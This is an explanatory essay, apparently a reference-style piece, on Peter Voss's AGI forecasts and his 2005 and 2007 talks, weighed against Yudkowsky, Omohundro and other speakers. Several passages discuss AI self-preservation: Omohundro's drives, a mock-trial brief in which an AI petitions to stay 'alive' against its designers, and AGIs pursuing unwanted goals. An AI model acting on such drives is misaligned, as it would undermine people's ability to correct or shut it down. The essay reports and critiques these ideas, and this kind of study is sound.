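# Peter Voss's talks at the Singularity Summit and transhumanist conferences

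## Peter Voss, the Singularity Institute and the idea of AGI

Peter Voss is an engineer and software entrepreneur who has spent more than two decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn any kind of task, as a person can. Ordinary AI handles only the domain its programmers had in mind. From 2005 onward, Voss also told audiences of futurists that AGI was a few years away and would make human life much better. Some of his hosts were less sure that it would benefit people. The chief goal of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which hosted him in San Francisco in September 2007, was to ensure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people, as the science journalist Ronald Bailey reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007).

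### Voss's career and the naming of AGI

A native of Germany, Voss moved to South Africa at the age of 12. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, a biography on a futurist nonprofit's website, traces his start in electronics: he worked as a production electrician on diesel generators, rose to test engineer, and then designed large static inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. In 1979 he founded a company that built microprocessor-controlled systems for industry. A second company, Ohio Group, sold complete computer systems to medium-sized businesses, and its first big success was a package that firms used to run their accounts, purchasing and supply chains. It went public in 1987 with a staff of 400. Voss sold it in 1992 and moved to the United States in 1995. (The biography has 13 years passing between founding and listing, which its own dates rule out. The Atlas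 Society's *Peter Voss* gives seven years, which fits the founding date of about 1980 in Podbean's *About Peter Voss*.)

Voss turned to AI because he was disappointed with his own company's software. In a 2024 interview with Intel, he recalled being proud of the software but struck by how dumb it was, with no common sense and no ability to reason or learn. He spent five years studying intelligence, including work on a South African project to develop a test of mental abilities free of cultural bias. Voss computerised the test and became convinced that metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking, predicts general intelligence better than any other trait. In December 2001 he founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. to develop a general-purpose AI engine that he could sell.

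The Lifeboat and Atlas Society biographies both say that Voss coined the term "AGI" with others in 2001. Voss told Intel that he did so in 2002 with Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. Goertzel, an AI researcher, was then editing a book on human-level AI with Cassio Pennachin, and has given two accounts of the term's origin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that he had doubts about his working title, "Real AI", and e-mailed friends for something better. Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". This account does not mention Voss. In a podcast interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel says he thinks either Legg or Voss came up with the term, and that each may believe he invented it. He says part of their reasoning was that psychologists already spoke of general intelligence, the "g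 factor" behind IQ.

Voss's chapter for the book gives a firmer date. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) uses the abbreviation AGI throughout, and the version that went online on 22 August 2002 calls the forthcoming book *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. So the group was using the phrase by that summer, while the old title, *Real AI*, was still in use. Legg co-wrote one section of the chapter, so the two men were working closely, and each might easily remember the idea as his own.

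Neither was the first to use the term. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had already written about "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned that new technologies could set off an arms race. According to the passage quoted on Stack Exchange, he meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do the work of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Goertzel learned of this only after his own book had come out. There is good reason to credit Voss with helping to spread the term, but much less reason to credit him with coining it.

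### Three schools of thought about the Singularity

The events at which Voss spoke took much of their vocabulary from the idea of the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence arises and the future becomes hard to predict. People often used the word to mean different things. In September 2007, the month of Voss's summit talk, Singularity Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

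The event horizon school goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In this view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a world with better brains will differ in kind from anything people know. On the strong version, nobody can predict that world, just as nobody can foresee the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, without playing chess at its level. In *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he mentioned a critic's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

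The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances. In this view, people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they saw in their own past. The school's strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to estimate when AI will arrive. Kurzweil expected people to keep up by merging with their machines, a form of intelligence augmentation, which means raising human intelligence directly.

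The third school, Yudkowsky's own, expects an intelligence explosion. He traces the idea to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, which argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated improvement. Yudkowsky compares the strong form to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on whether each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round brings about 107 times as much improvement as the first, but if it is 0.9, the rounds keep shrinking and together never add up to more than ten times the original step. The argument does not establish whether the average for a real AI would be above or below one. Speed adds to the effect. At the 2007 summit, Bailey reported, Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine a mind running a million times faster than a brain, which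 would get through a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what the event horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will continue at a human pace when humans no longer set that pace.

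Voss's technical ideas put him closest to the third school. They rest on seed AI, a program that understands its own design well enough to improve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a program as using its intelligence to make a smarter version of itself. He thinks the step from human-level machines to superintelligence is likely to take much less time than reaching human level. Writers on the subject call that step the take-off. A hard take-off lasts hours or days, and a soft one lasts years or decades. Voss later added his own term, "firm take-off", for one that lasts months.

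### The institute, Terasem and the transhumanists

A longer take-off would give people more time to correct a mistake. The Singularity Institute's approach was to get the design right beforehand, and it used the term Friendly AI for advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for people. Researchers often describe an agent's goals by a utility function, which scores possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. The difficulty is finding a function that gives its highest scores to outcomes people would actually want. Steve Omohundro, another speaker in 2007, used the name "AI drives" for subgoals, such as self-preservation, that almost any goal gives a rational agent reason to pursue. Voss wrote an essay about the institute's guidelines for building Friendly AI.

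The institute was founded in 2000 and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started its public event, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford University in 2006, and it ran every year until 2012. About 600 people attended the second summit, at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts. Kurzweil spoke by video link, and the programme also included sceptics about acceleration, such as Google's research director Peter Norvig, who pointed out that world economic output and life expectancy had grown at a steady pace.

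Voss's 2005 audience had a different main interest, extending human life through technology. Martine Rothblatt and Bina Aspen Rothblatt founded the Terasem Movement for this purpose, which includes preserving a person's consciousness in digital form. Its charitable arm, incorporated in 2002, held yearly workshops and colloquia. Terasem is part of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and low intelligence. Bostrom says transhumanism's themes include the eradication of disease, space colonization and the possible creation of superintelligent machines.

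Extropianism was an early and strongly optimistic form of transhumanism, which the philosopher Max More set out in a list of principles. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel describes how it spread through the magazine *Extropy*, whose first issue in 1988 ran to 50 copies, then an e-mail list in 1991 and a conference in 1994. Voss wrote an essay called "Extropy NOW!", and his biographies present extropianism as the best expression of his interest in overcoming human limits. When Goertzel was looking for contributors to his book, he turned to Voss, whom he knew from transhumanist circles.

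### The direct path to AGI

Unlike most people at these conferences, Voss had a design. His 2002 chapter begins by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, where more intelligence means coping with more complex and less familiar situations. It defines general intelligence as the domain-independent skills a system needs to acquire knowledge and skills in many domains. However much a system already knows, it must be able to learn by itself to qualify, both from what its senses happen to take in and from its own experiments. Its goals must guide what it learns, and it must connect new knowledge with old and revise its knowledge as circumstances change.

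Voss admitted that making a system more general can make it worse at a particular task. He wrote that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its engineers had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness. But he thought that specialised programs owed their success to human intelligence. The world offers far more detail than any system can process, and in conventional AI people select and format the data before the program receives it. This "additional intelligence resides in the human, not the software". An AGI would have to choose for itself which data to process and in how much detail.

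From this he derived a list of basic abilities. The system must remember and recognise patterns, and relate them by similarity, difference and association. It must also learn and carry out actions, evaluate feedback about its goals, and adjust its own settings. Adjusting its own settings is a simple form of the metacognition that had impressed him in human test-takers.

In the chapter's boldest claim, Voss held that language, logic and abstract thought need no new foundation because they are elaborations of the same pattern processing. He concluded that a machine with the learning ability of a higher ape or a young child would be most of the way to a human mind. He called the point controversial. In support he cited the small genetic differences between people and higher animals and the short time in which evolution produced them. That is thin evidence for an engineer, since a small change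 in a genome can make a large difference to a brain, and Voss had no system that had advanced from that level of learning to human thought. His development plan still depended on the claim. It postponed language and formal logic, and it left out robotics because he thought Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking showed how little sensation or movement a mind needs.

The engine consisted of a central store, a control system, and a set of "probes" that served as senses and limbs. A probe turned what it sensed into a vector, a list of numbers that each measured one feature. The store compared this vector with the patterns it already held. If the new pattern fell within an old one's tolerance, the engine merged the two by shifting the old one slightly, which Voss called "nudging". Links connected patterns that occurred together or in sequence, so that recognising one made its neighbours easier to recognise.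 Other links led from patterns to actions. The engine learned actions from a teacher or by random exploration, and reinforcement then strengthened or weakened the links. Another probe let the engine monitor and control its own internal states. The engine ran on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory, and could process several complex patterns a second against more than a million stored features.

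Voss proposed testing the engine in simple two-dimensional virtual worlds. As a security monitor, it would watch a scene to learn what was normal, learn minor disturbances from examples, and raise the alarm at anything else. As a sight assistant, it would name at least a hundred objects on spoken command, and as a maze explorer, it would learn which objects helped or hurt it. He acknowledged that earlier programs had done all these things, but one engine doing all of them without task-specific programming would be new. The chapter presents these tests as goals and reports no scores.

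Seed AI lay beyond them and would come in two stages. Programmers would first code the basic skills with which the system acquires knowledge. Later the system would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. Voss saw a great advantage over brains here. Engineers learned to fly by building planes, he argued, and never had to reverse-engineer a bird. A designed mind could likewise have perfect recall when it wanted it, a simple path to more speed and capacity, and access to its own specifications. Voss titled another essay "Why Machines will become Hyper-Intelligent before Humans do", which shows that he considered AI a faster route than intelligence augmentation.

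Few researchers were taking the direct path to general intelligence, and Voss thought this was more because they had given up on the goal than because they had tried and failed. In his caricature of the field, 80% of people working in AI do not believe in general intelligence; of the rest, 80% think human-level AI is impossible or very distant; of those left, 80% work on specialised projects for commercial or academic reasons; and 80% of the remainder have a poor conceptual framework. That leaves 16 researchers in every 10,000. His serious explanations were the quick returns on narrow projects, the bad name that disputes over IQ had given to general intelligence, and the memory of early failures.

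In the section they wrote together, Voss and Legg respond to some researchers who argued for other approaches. Researchers in embodied cognitive science, who study intelligence through agents acting in an environment, held that every such agent is fitted to a niche. Voss and Legg replied that people handle problems far outside any niche they evolved in. This shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that Voss's short list of abilities is enough to produce it. They also objected to Cyc, a long-running project to enter millions of common-sense facts into a database, because a computer that has never encountered a cat gets little meaning from facts about cats. Voss also faulted neural network research for its "overwhelming focus" on back-propagation, a training method that works backwards from a network's errors to correct its connections. He considered it powerful but poorly suited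 to a system that has to learn continuously, one experience at a time.

Voss gives no date for AGI in the chapter. He promises practical results "in the foreseeable future" but warns that a system of human capacity will take very substantial resources. He does not discuss how to keep such a system friendly, and he touches on danger only when he mentions that some researchers have moral objections to AGI or are afraid of it. His philosophy may help explain why he did not share these concerns. Voss is largely sympathetic to Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of reason and self-interest, and has written essays that try to derive ethics from rational principles. Someone who thinks morality follows from clear reasoning has grounds to expect a better reasoner to be more moral, and Voss later said this about machines.

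## The 2005 Terasem lecture: why AGI was close and would do people good

On 10 December 2005, Voss told Terasem's first Colloquium on the Law of Transhuman Persons, in Melbourne Beach, Florida, that AGI would arrive too soon for the law to prepare for it. Terasem held later colloquia on the same date, International Human Rights Day, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (2012). Voss turned his lecture into an article for the first issue of Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2006).

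Martine Rothblatt said in her own talk that she had modelled the event on the first colloquium on the law of outer space. About thirty technologists and lawyers attended that colloquium in 1958, twenty years before a spacecraft first crashed to Earth. A treaty banning national sovereignty over space followed nine years later, and a treaty on liability for damage six years after that. Using Kurzweil's projections, Rothblatt expected computers with human-level intelligence within twenty years, which would give lawyers time to follow the same course. On Voss's forecast, AGI would arrive before lawyers following that schedule had finished their first treaty.

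### The forecast

Voss (2006) began with the difference between AGI and conventional AI, which he still thought came down to learning. A dictionary contains plenty of knowledge, he said, but is not intelligent because it cannot learn. He added that an AGI would recognise when a rule has exceptions, just as people who learn never to hurt anyone also understand that the rule changes when someone attacks them.

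Voss expected AGI to develop in stages. A machine that learned from experience, as children do, would become aware of itself, a claim he acknowledged was controversial. It would then reach a stage he called "ready to learn", a phrase from developmental psychology, when it knew enough to "hit the books" on its own. At some point it would become a seed AI, and he thought it would quickly become a very good programmer with its own blueprints to work from.

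Voss said that AGI required no new fundamental technology. He was convinced that it would arrive in less than ten years. His company projected three to six, between the end of 2008 and the end of 2011.

Voss offered little evidence for these dates. He said he had no room to support his more controversial statements and gave a reading list instead. Of its five entries, three were by Voss or his company, one was a novel and one was a paper by Bostrom. He also warned that experts and the literature might not support his view, because most people in AI worked on narrow problems such as vision. That was a fair description of the field, but it left the lawyers in the audience with no independent way to check the forecast. He blamed AI's bad reputation on researchers who had thought, about fifty years earlier, that they could solve the problem in five or ten years, though his own estimate was no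 longer than theirs.

Voss predicted a "firm take-off", with a speed between two other predictions. Some people thought a seed AI could bring on the Singularity within twenty-four hours, while others thought AIs would take twenty to fifty years to become smarter than people. Voss argued that take-off would not happen overnight because there are practical limits on how fast anyone can improve hardware and redesign systems. These limits are a good reason to doubt the twenty-four-hour scenario, but they do not show that take-off would be over in months, since they could also stretch it over years.

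Voss also thought that nobody could prevent AGI, because too many people around the world already had the essential knowledge and no law could take it away. He didn't think people could reduce its impact by improving themselves first, since he still thought upgrading a brain was much harder than building a separate machine. He expected people to need the machines' help to upgrade their brains.

Voss said little about the legal questions that the colloquium had met to discuss, because he believed AGI would develop too fast for the legal system to respond. He joked that he might lose his green card for saying so. He predicted that people would be scared of other people's AGIs, and that governments might keep the technology for themselves and try to ban it for everyone else, but he thought there would be no time for a ban to work.

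### Why he expected a good outcome

Voss was optimistic partly because he thought an AGI would probably lack the drives evolution gave people, including the desire for life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, and the survival instincts that often make them behave badly. He said it would have a mind of its own "in some very important sense", but no agenda of its own unless someone specifically designed one into it. He saw little reason for anyone to do that, since people want machines that do things for them.

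Voss also believed that an AGI would be moral because it would be rational and would think through the consequences of its actions better than people do. He called honesty and integrity "just a by-product of rationality", a view based on his earlier writing about ethics. His reading list included one of those essays, "True Morality", which the journal misprinted as "True Mortality".

Voss thought AGI would also improve its users. Each person would have one as an assistant, friend and "wise oracle", and would come to trust it with their deepest secrets. When someone was about to lose their temper, it could whisper in their ear and ask whether this was really a smart thing to do. Voss thought everyone ultimately wants people to be happy and live good lives, but many short-term decisions, such as starting wars, have the opposite result. Better foresight would therefore make people more moral.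 In time they would be unable to tell the AGI's decisions from their own, which he considered a benefit because they would take on its rationality.

Voss expected similar effects on society as a whole. If AGIs took over many jobs and did them better, there might be less poverty and desperation. He said societies tend to become more benevolent as they grow richer and meet people's basic needs. Fewer unhappy people would mean fewer people with a grudge, which mattered because technology was giving individuals and small groups more ways to do great damage. Voss mentioned runaway biotechnology and "gray goo" (out-of-control nanotechnology), drawing on Bostrom's paper about threats to human survival. He thought AGI might provide tools to prevent such disasters or protect people from them directly.

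Voss acknowledged some dangers, saying that an AGI built by a military to kill enemies would presumably have a different psychology from one built by his own company to help people in their daily lives. He was much more worried about people misusing AGI than about AGI itself, and he found an AGI without a mind of its own more frightening than one with a mind. He argued that a tool is only as moral as its user, whereas a mind "may well be benign, rational, and moral". He also asked whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers", making good people better and bad people worse. He said he had not explored this question much but had a strong sense that AGIs would make people more rational and moral.

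### Yudkowsky's talk at the same colloquium

Yudkowsky also spoke in Florida, and like Voss he stressed that an AI would not inherit what evolution gave to people. His argument, in the journal's second issue, begins with why people everywhere have the same basic emotions. If a trait needs six genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one person in a million would have all six. Each part of a complex trait therefore has to become nearly universal before evolution can build on it. Because everyone shares this mental machinery, people forget that it exists and imagine it in things that lack it, as when they explained lightning by the anger of a god.

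Yudkowsky pointed out that a hug feels pleasant only because evolution wired the brain that way. The programmers of an AI would have to make every such choice themselves, including whether it felt pleasure or pain at all. He concluded that they would have far more power over it than parents have over a child, since no upbringing can turn a human child into a fish. Voss thought that a machine without evolved instincts would be harmless unless someone designed it to do harm. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought an AI would have no default nature if its programmers failed to choose one.

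Most of his talk concerned what designers owe to the AI. Some people in the audience wanted to protect AIs from slavery and murder. He told them that this was admirable, but that they were assuming an AI would mind such treatment, and that how programmers build it matters more than how society treats it. The assumption was a natural one at Terasem. The same issue of its journal included a brief from a mock trial in which an AI petitions to stay "alive" against her designers' wishes.

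Yudkowsky (2006) and Voss agreed that an AI would not automatically want to live or be free, but they disagreed about what to build. Yudkowsky hoped to create a powerful "optimization process" that was not a person, much as natural selection produces complex designs without being a person. He warned designers against building an AI that talks about its sense of self, resents social exclusion, or combines a powerful model of itself with learning through pleasure and pain, unless they were ready to take responsibility for a new intelligent species. Voss expected his AGI to have a concept of itself, and his 2002 engine learned by reinforcement. If that reinforcement amounted to pleasure and pain, he was planning the kind of machine Yudkowsky warned against.

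Yudkowsky said little in Florida about danger to people and did not directly object to Voss's case. According to the journal's biographical note, he was best known for the view that the Singularity would enormously benefit humanity and that people should therefore try to accelerate it.

### Can an AGI have a mind but no agenda?

An AGI of the kind Voss described would need some goals. In his 2002 design, goals guide what the system learns, and in Florida he predicted that it would study by itself and improve its own program. Something has to make it do so, as Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, had argued four months earlier on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) wrote that a seed AI needs a motivational system underneath its intelligence, with curiosity as the default, because without that "it just lies in the crib and dribbles".

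Voss probably meant that an AGI could be curious without being ambitious. It might carry out the tasks people give it and have no plans for a life of its own, much as a consultant can work hard for a company without wanting to run it. This is coherent, but such a machine still has an agenda while it works on a task. A long or difficult task can also give it a reason to keep itself running, as Omohundro argued at the 2007 summit, so its lack of evolved survival instincts is less reassuring than it sounds.

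This also conflicts with Voss's fear of mindless tools. He thought an AGI with a mind would be safer because it might be moral when its owner was not. That would make a difference only if the AGI refused some of its owner's orders, which it could do only if it cared about something other than what its owner wanted. Voss's best answer is that a conscience can forbid actions without proposing any, so an AGI could refuse to help with a murder and still have no projects of its own. But he would then need to explain where the conscience comes from, and his only explanation was that it comes with rationality.

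### Does good reasoning lead to good ends?

In a comment on *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, a reader argued against this explanation. An AI's supreme goal can be anything the machine is able to represent, the commenter wrote, however general its intelligence. A designer can put the goal in one part of the program and the problem-solving in another. Even a pocket calculator works this way. The argument shows that someone could build a highly intelligent machine with bad goals, though not that every method of building AGI would produce one. But Voss had said that AGIs would "inherently" have many moral virtues, which is a much stronger claim than that some of them would.

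Voss's own philosophy makes the claim harder to defend. In Rand's ethics, virtues such as honesty and justice are means to a person's own happiness. This gives people a reason to be honest, since they have to live among others. But Voss told his audience that AGIs would probably not desire life or happiness, so they would not share this reason. Even for people, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, self-interest gives no reason to stay honest when a lie would benefit them and nobody would find out. A machine much cleverer than the people around it might often be in that position.

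One attempt to find a firmer link between reason and morality, *Logical Foundations for Ethical AI*, holds that some ethical principles bind every rational agent, just as no amount of intelligence can make two and two equal five. It appeals to Immanuel Kant, who tried to derive morality from pure reason, and to the game theorist Robert Axelrod, who showed how cooperation can arise from self-interest. Axelrod's result helps Voss only a little, because it depends on players who meet repeatedly and can punish one another, and people might be unable to punish a far more capable machine.

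András Kornai also proposes morality as a restraint on AGI. He points out that logic limits what any machine can do. For example, no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however it rewrites its own code. But Voss needed a limit on the goals a rational machine would have, and philosophers still disagree about whether reason provides such a limit.

His argument for the personal adviser was stronger. Many people have decent aims but fail to live up to them through haste or temper, and a patient adviser could help them. The argument does not need the machine to supply any morality, because its user already has some. But this also means that the adviser's foresight would help users who want to hurt others. The advice might also be poor. Voss expected an AGI to be "extremely naïve" in some ways, since it would never go to kindergarten, play with friends or have its dog die. He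 hoped people would no longer be able to tell its decisions from their own, but that would make its mistakes hard to notice.

### Misuse, a fast take-off and weak law

Voss worried most about misuse, and his forecasts make that danger considerably worse. If take-off lasts only months, whoever builds the first AGI may gain an enormous advantage before anyone else can respond. If the law is powerless as well, the builder's conscience may be the only check on how they use it. Voss hoped that AGI's good influence on its users would reduce the danger. But that influence would depend on people gradually coming to trust the AGI's advice, and a malicious owner could do harm with a single order. The influence would also require an AGI with a mind of its own, and an army would probably prefer an obedient tool.

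His best reply is that people cannot choose the speed. If nobody can stop or regulate AGI, it is better for people who mean well to build it first. A short take-off would leave rivals little time to catch up, and the well-meaning builders could use the machine to protect everyone else. But almost any builder, including an army, can believe that it means well. The reply also fits badly with Voss's reason for thinking AGI unstoppable, which is that people all over the world have the essential knowledge. If they do, rivals might be only weeks behind the leader.

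Voss's low opinion of regulation was common among people who expected the Singularity. The Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), its long explanation of how to design a benevolent machine, predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Bill Hibbard, who wanted governments to regulate AI, quoted the passage in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) and objected that it was a fundamental error to overlook the importance of politics in making AI safe.

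The institute at least offered an alternative to the law, since it wanted developers to build in safety from the start. Voss seems to have preferred to leave that work until later. In a 2003 mailing-list exchange with Hibbard, Durant Schoon mentioned that Voss and Goertzel disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that nobody should try to build a mind before finding a way to make it safe. Schoon (2003) suggested in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that the dispute may have been about when to work on Friendliness rather than whether to. He thought the answer depended partly on how seriously one took the possibility of a danger arising too fast for people to correct. Waiting makes sense if early AGIs improve slowly, because engineers can then study real machines before the stakes are high. With a firm take-off, they would have only months. In Florida, Voss said his company had a core group of advisers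 who were trying to think ahead, but he did not describe any safety measures.

He also dismissed the idea of giving AGIs legal protection. Voss said that AGIs would not really want life or power, and that if they did, they would be "quite capable of looking after themselves". Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the possibility that AGIs would want such things, which is alarming for anyone worried about conflict between people and machines. They argue that AGIs will by default pursue goals that people do not want, which puts the two sides in competition and could lead to catastrophic violence. They propose giving AGIs basic rights under private law, which covers matters such as contracts and property, so that both sides have more to gain from trade than from fighting. They do not think that such rights would prevent every conflict, and they also consider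 placing legal duties directly on AGIs.

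## The 2007 Singularity Summit: Voss's talk and the other speakers' warnings

In San Francisco, Voss spoke alongside people who were much more worried about AGI than he was. The Singularity Institute held its second summit on 8 and 9 September 2007, on the theme of "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". The institute's director, Emerson (2007), wrote in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that tickets cost only $50 because the institute wanted a large audience. Bailey put attendance at about 600, but Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, put it at about 1,000. The theatre had 962 seats, according to Abate (2007) in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, so Omohundro's figure would mean a full house.

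Voss called his talk "Increased Intelligence, Improved Life". He spoke directly after Omohundro, probably on Saturday afternoon. The institute put recordings of the talks online, but the main written account of Voss's is one paragraph in Bailey's report for *Reason* magazine, which also quotes Voss's forecast. Bailey gives Voss's conclusions but very little of his reasoning.

Bailey's summaries are also not always exact. James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, told the summit about the Storm worm, a malicious program then spreading across the internet. Bailey reported that it had infected more than 50 million computers. According to the transcript Hughes published, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), the worm had infected up to two million computers, and 56 million was the number of infected messages at its peak. Bailey may have made similar errors about Voss.

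### Cheaper goods and a moral adviser

Voss promised that very intelligent AIs would lower costs, make products better and safer, raise living standards everywhere, and eliminate poverty in developing countries. But cheaper goods help people with an income most, and Hughes expected AI to take most jobs by the middle of the century, citing one prediction of 50% unemployment by 2050. He argued that countries would have to loosen the link between work and income, for example by paying everyone a "social wage" out of what the machines produce. If Hughes was right, AI could make it possible to end poverty, but governments would still have to decide to do it.

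Voss also repeated his idea from Florida of a moral adviser for everyone. Bailey wondered whether he could really ignore the "suggestions" of an assistant so much smarter than he was. A user who cannot follow an adviser's reasoning can judge it only by results, which works well enough for advice about whether to send an angry letter, because the results come quickly, but badly for advice about whether to support a war.

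### A hundred thousand scientists

Voss's most concrete example was about ageing. He asked the audience to imagine AIs equivalent to 100,000 scientists with PhDs, working on life extension around the clock. A full-time scientist works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so if the AIs thought at human speed, each would do the work of 4.2 people and the whole group that of 420,000. Yudkowsky asked the same audience to imagine machines that think a million times faster than people, and at that speed one machine could do the work of 4.2 million people.

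In late 2008, however, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by itself, which he called "thinkism." He argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the literature and thinking about it. Someone has to do the experiments, and each takes as long as the cell's metabolism requires. Computer simulations help less than they seem to, because scientists must test them against real cells in real time. Kelly thought that AI would speed up science, but that immortality would still take many generations of experiments on living things.

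The size of the problem depends on how much of a study is spent waiting. Suppose a study of ageing takes ten years, with two for planning and analysis and eight for seeing how long the subjects live. If AIs eliminated the time spent on planning and analysis, the study would still take eight years. More scientists could run more studies at once, which would help if there were many promising treatments and too few people to test them. But they would need laboratories, animals and volunteers, and each study would take as long as before.

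*Think Twice*, a blog post arguing against Kelly, says that cleverer minds need less evidence. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before they built microscopes. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information. *Think Twice* also says that experiments can go faster. Science advanced unusually quickly during the six years of the Second World War, when governments spent heavily on research and put large groups of talented people to work together. According to the post, an AI could do the same by gathering resources and making thousands or millions of copies of itself.

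The balloons and lenses are good evidence that people overlook discoveries they already have the means to make, and the equivalent of 420,000 scientists might find many of these. The Napoleon example is weaker because people recognise him from portraits they have already seen, whereas nobody yet knows how to stop ageing. Engineers were already working on radar and jet engines before the war began, and neither required waiting for anyone to grow old.

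The AIs might help most by finding a measurement, perhaps in the blood, that shows within months whether a treatment slows ageing. Even then, scientists would have to follow some people for years to confirm that the measurement predicts how long they live. Voss's example makes a good case that AI would speed up the research, but one can't tell from the number of scientists how much faster it would go.

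### How soon?

Voss told the summit that AI would "almost certainly" arrive in less than ten years (before September 2017), and "quite likely" in less than five (before September 2012). He had also said less than ten years in December 2005, so his outer limit had moved 21 months, from December 2015 to September 2017.

Goertzel was equally optimistic but kept to his date of 2016. In 2006 he had said ten years, and he called his 2007 talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". At the 2009 summit he said that seven were left, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported. His forecast was bolder than Voss's in that it covered the Singularity as well as AGI, but it depended on people making the effort.

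Others expected a longer wait. Kurzweil predicted that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate a brain, and that AIs would exist before 2030. Hughes thought machine minds greater than human ones were very likely within 50 years, though he said he had probably believed this since he was twelve and had no calculations to support it. Barney Pell, who was building a search engine that could understand ordinary language, said AI researchers expected a machine able to do the jobs of high school students within 100 years, according to Corwin (2007), in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007*.

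Norvig looked for evidence by searching Google Scholar for papers containing both "AI" and "unlike previous", and found that researchers had been claiming breakthroughs in much the same way since 1968. *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007) reports that he concluded the field was not on the verge of a major discovery. This is a weak test, because authors have reason to call their work new whether or not a breakthrough is coming, but it does show why Voss's confidence was weak evidence by itself. Norvig also listed what he thought an AGI would need, including logic that handles probabilities and efficient learning from large amounts of data as they arrive. Voss agreed about continuous learning but had put off formal logic until later in his own plan.

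Yudkowsky and Voss disagreed more about how much science was still needed than about hardware. According to *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), on David Orban's blog, Yudkowsky said that a billion operations a second could be enough for an intelligence explosion, but that people would need another hundred years' worth of science to write the program. Voss's 2002 engine already ran on a 2 GHz processor, and he thought the science was nearly complete as well.

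### Omohundro's argument about self-improving machines

Omohundro had founded a company, Self-Aware Systems, to build a self-improving AI, and he wanted to know what any such system would be like. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) argued that all such systems would develop in the same direction, even though each version could differ from the one before.

His starting point was the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. A rational agent in this theory has a utility function and a separate set of beliefs about how likely each outcome is. For each action *a*, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

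EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then chooses the action with the highest total, which is called the action's expected utility. Most AI programs in 2007 did not work this way, and neither do people. Omohundro thought that self-improving machines would come to work this way because any other way of choosing is wasteful.

Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Someone with inconsistent beliefs about probability has a similar weakness, since a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that will lose them money whatever happens. He called such weaknesses vulnerabilities and said that an agent without any must behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

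Animals have vulnerabilities because evolution removes only those that have mattered in the past. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and came back every day for a month to attack it. A self-improving machine could look for such mistakes in advance and correct them.

The theorem alone is not enough to predict what a machine will do, because almost any behaviour looks rational if the agent's preferences are strange enough. A person who enjoys driving, for example, loses nothing by going in circles. Omohundro also needed to assume that the machine's goals concern the state of the world and are easier to achieve with more resources, by which he meant space, time, matter and usable energy. He thought this was true of almost any goal, and he derived four drives from it.

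The first is efficiency, getting more out of the resources the machine already has. Omohundro compared this with dividing the space in a body between the heart and the lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly smaller lungs would hurt, the heart should grow until extra space is worth the same in either organ. A machine could divide its memory the same way, storing a meeting with a tiger in full and forgetting events that will never matter again.

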